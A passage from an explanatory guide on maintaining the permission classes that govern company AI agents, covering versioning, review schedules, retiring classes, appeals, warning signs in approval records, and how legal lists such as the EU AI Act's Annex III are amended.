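2. Attach each exception to a single request, or give it an end date. In the example above, the cap would have returned to 5,000 dollars once the company had replaced the machine.
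3. Number every version, and record who changed it and why. A task already under way keeps the version it began with. If the new version closes a dangerous gap, the company stops the task and asks for fresh approval.
4. Replay past requests against a new version before it takes effect. Of 500 logged requests, perhaps 460 would run as before, 28 would lose a permission they had used, and 12 would gain one. The owner reads those 40.
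5. Review classes that can pay or publish every three months and classes that only read once a year. A new tool, a new law or a change in the developer's policy should also prompt a review.

The third step is consistent with McGuinness's draft, in which nobody can edit an approved task. The fourth covers only effects on past requests, so somebody should also think through what an attacker could do with the 12 new permissions.

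Between reviews, the owner can add examples to a definition without changing the permissions. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, for example, illustrates how the main policy applies to agents, and Anthropic promises more examples as agents become more capable. Examples are quick to write and help both people and models with borderline requests. They can also change a rule without anyone noticing, so the owner should check at each review whether the examples still fit the definition.

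The owner splits and merges classes by the same rule the company used to draw up the original list. For instance, if the company buys a machine every month, a class for equipment purchases with a higher cap and a second approval is better than making an exception each time.

The owner should retire a class when it has had no requests for a year and nobody can say when it will next be needed. That means removing its permissions but keeping its name and definition, so that auditors can still read old records. Nobody should reuse the name. If "outreach" once meant writing to vendors and later means writing to journalists, a forgotten scheduled job could start running with the wrong permissions.

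#### Appeals

A user who thinks the system chose the wrong class needs an answer the same day, but a complaint that a class is badly defined can wait for the next review, or an earlier one if several people complain. Someone other than the owner should decide either complaint. OpenAI lets customers appeal when they believe it has enforced its policy wrongly, but it hears those appeals itself. A company with more than one department can do a little better by sending appeals to a department other than the owner's.

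People outside the company need a different kind of appeal. A rejected applicant wants a person to look at the application again and will not care whether the request belonged under "evaluating applicants" or "recruitment administration". The company should offer that review first. It can then check whether the wrong class contributed to the mistake.

#### Warning signs

Some problems show up in the records before anyone complains.

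| Sign | Possible cause | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| The residual class grows from 8 to 14 percent of requests | A new kind of work, or definitions that no longer fit | Read a sample of the leftovers |
| Managers approve nearly every request for the same missing permission | The template is too narrow, or managers have stopped reading | Check some approvals before widening anything |
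| Users often correct the assigned class | Two definitions overlap | Rewrite them or merge the classes |
| Almost no request uses a certain permission | An old exception that nobody removed | Remove it, unless a rare job needs it |
| One class takes a growing share of requests | Its template is so wide that users prefer it | Compare it with the first version |

Frequent overrides are the hardest of these to interpret. If managers approve 97 percent of requests to contact a new supplier, the agent may no longer need to ask, or the managers may be approving requests without looking at them. The owner can find out by slipping in a few test requests that should be refused and seeing whether the managers refuse them.

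A residual class may be small because the other classes fit the requests well, or because one of them has become broad enough to take any request. The taxonomy's owner should therefore check the largest class as closely as the residual class.

### How legal lists change

Legislatures have the strongest claim to define purposes that affect people's rights, but laws are much harder to revise. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act tries to combine legitimacy with some speed by letting the European Commission add uses to Annex III, the list of high-risk purposes, without new legislation. A new use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider factors such as how much people depend on the outcome and how easy it is to reverse. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can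 then block the change within three months, a period either can extend by another three.

The European Commission may also remove a use, but only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The company procedure above similarly makes it harder to widen a template than to narrow one.

Housing shows the limits of this power most clearly. Both OpenAI and Anthropic list it as a sensitive area, but Annex III does not mention ranking private tenants. The European Commission could argue that renting a home is an essential private service, an area Annex III already covers, and add tenant ranking there. If that argument failed, the Parliament and the Council would have to legislate.

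| List | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Uses within the areas of Annex III | European Commission | A delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block |
| The areas themselves | European Parliament and Council | New legislation |
| US uses presumed to be high-impact | Office of Management and Budget | A new memorandum |
| Therapy rules in Illinois | The state's legislature and governor | New legislation |

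The American memorandum is the quickest to change because one office can rewrite it. This helps it keep up with technology, but also means its categories can change when the government does. The memorandum issued in April 2025 replaced one that was barely a year old and merged its separate categories for rights and safety into a single "high-impact" category. Agencies had to reclassify systems they had only just finished classifying.

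A deployer can't control changes to laws or developer policies, but it can make them easier to follow. If each class records the laws and policies it depends on, the deployer can search for "Annex III" on the day that list changes and find every affected template without rereading them all.
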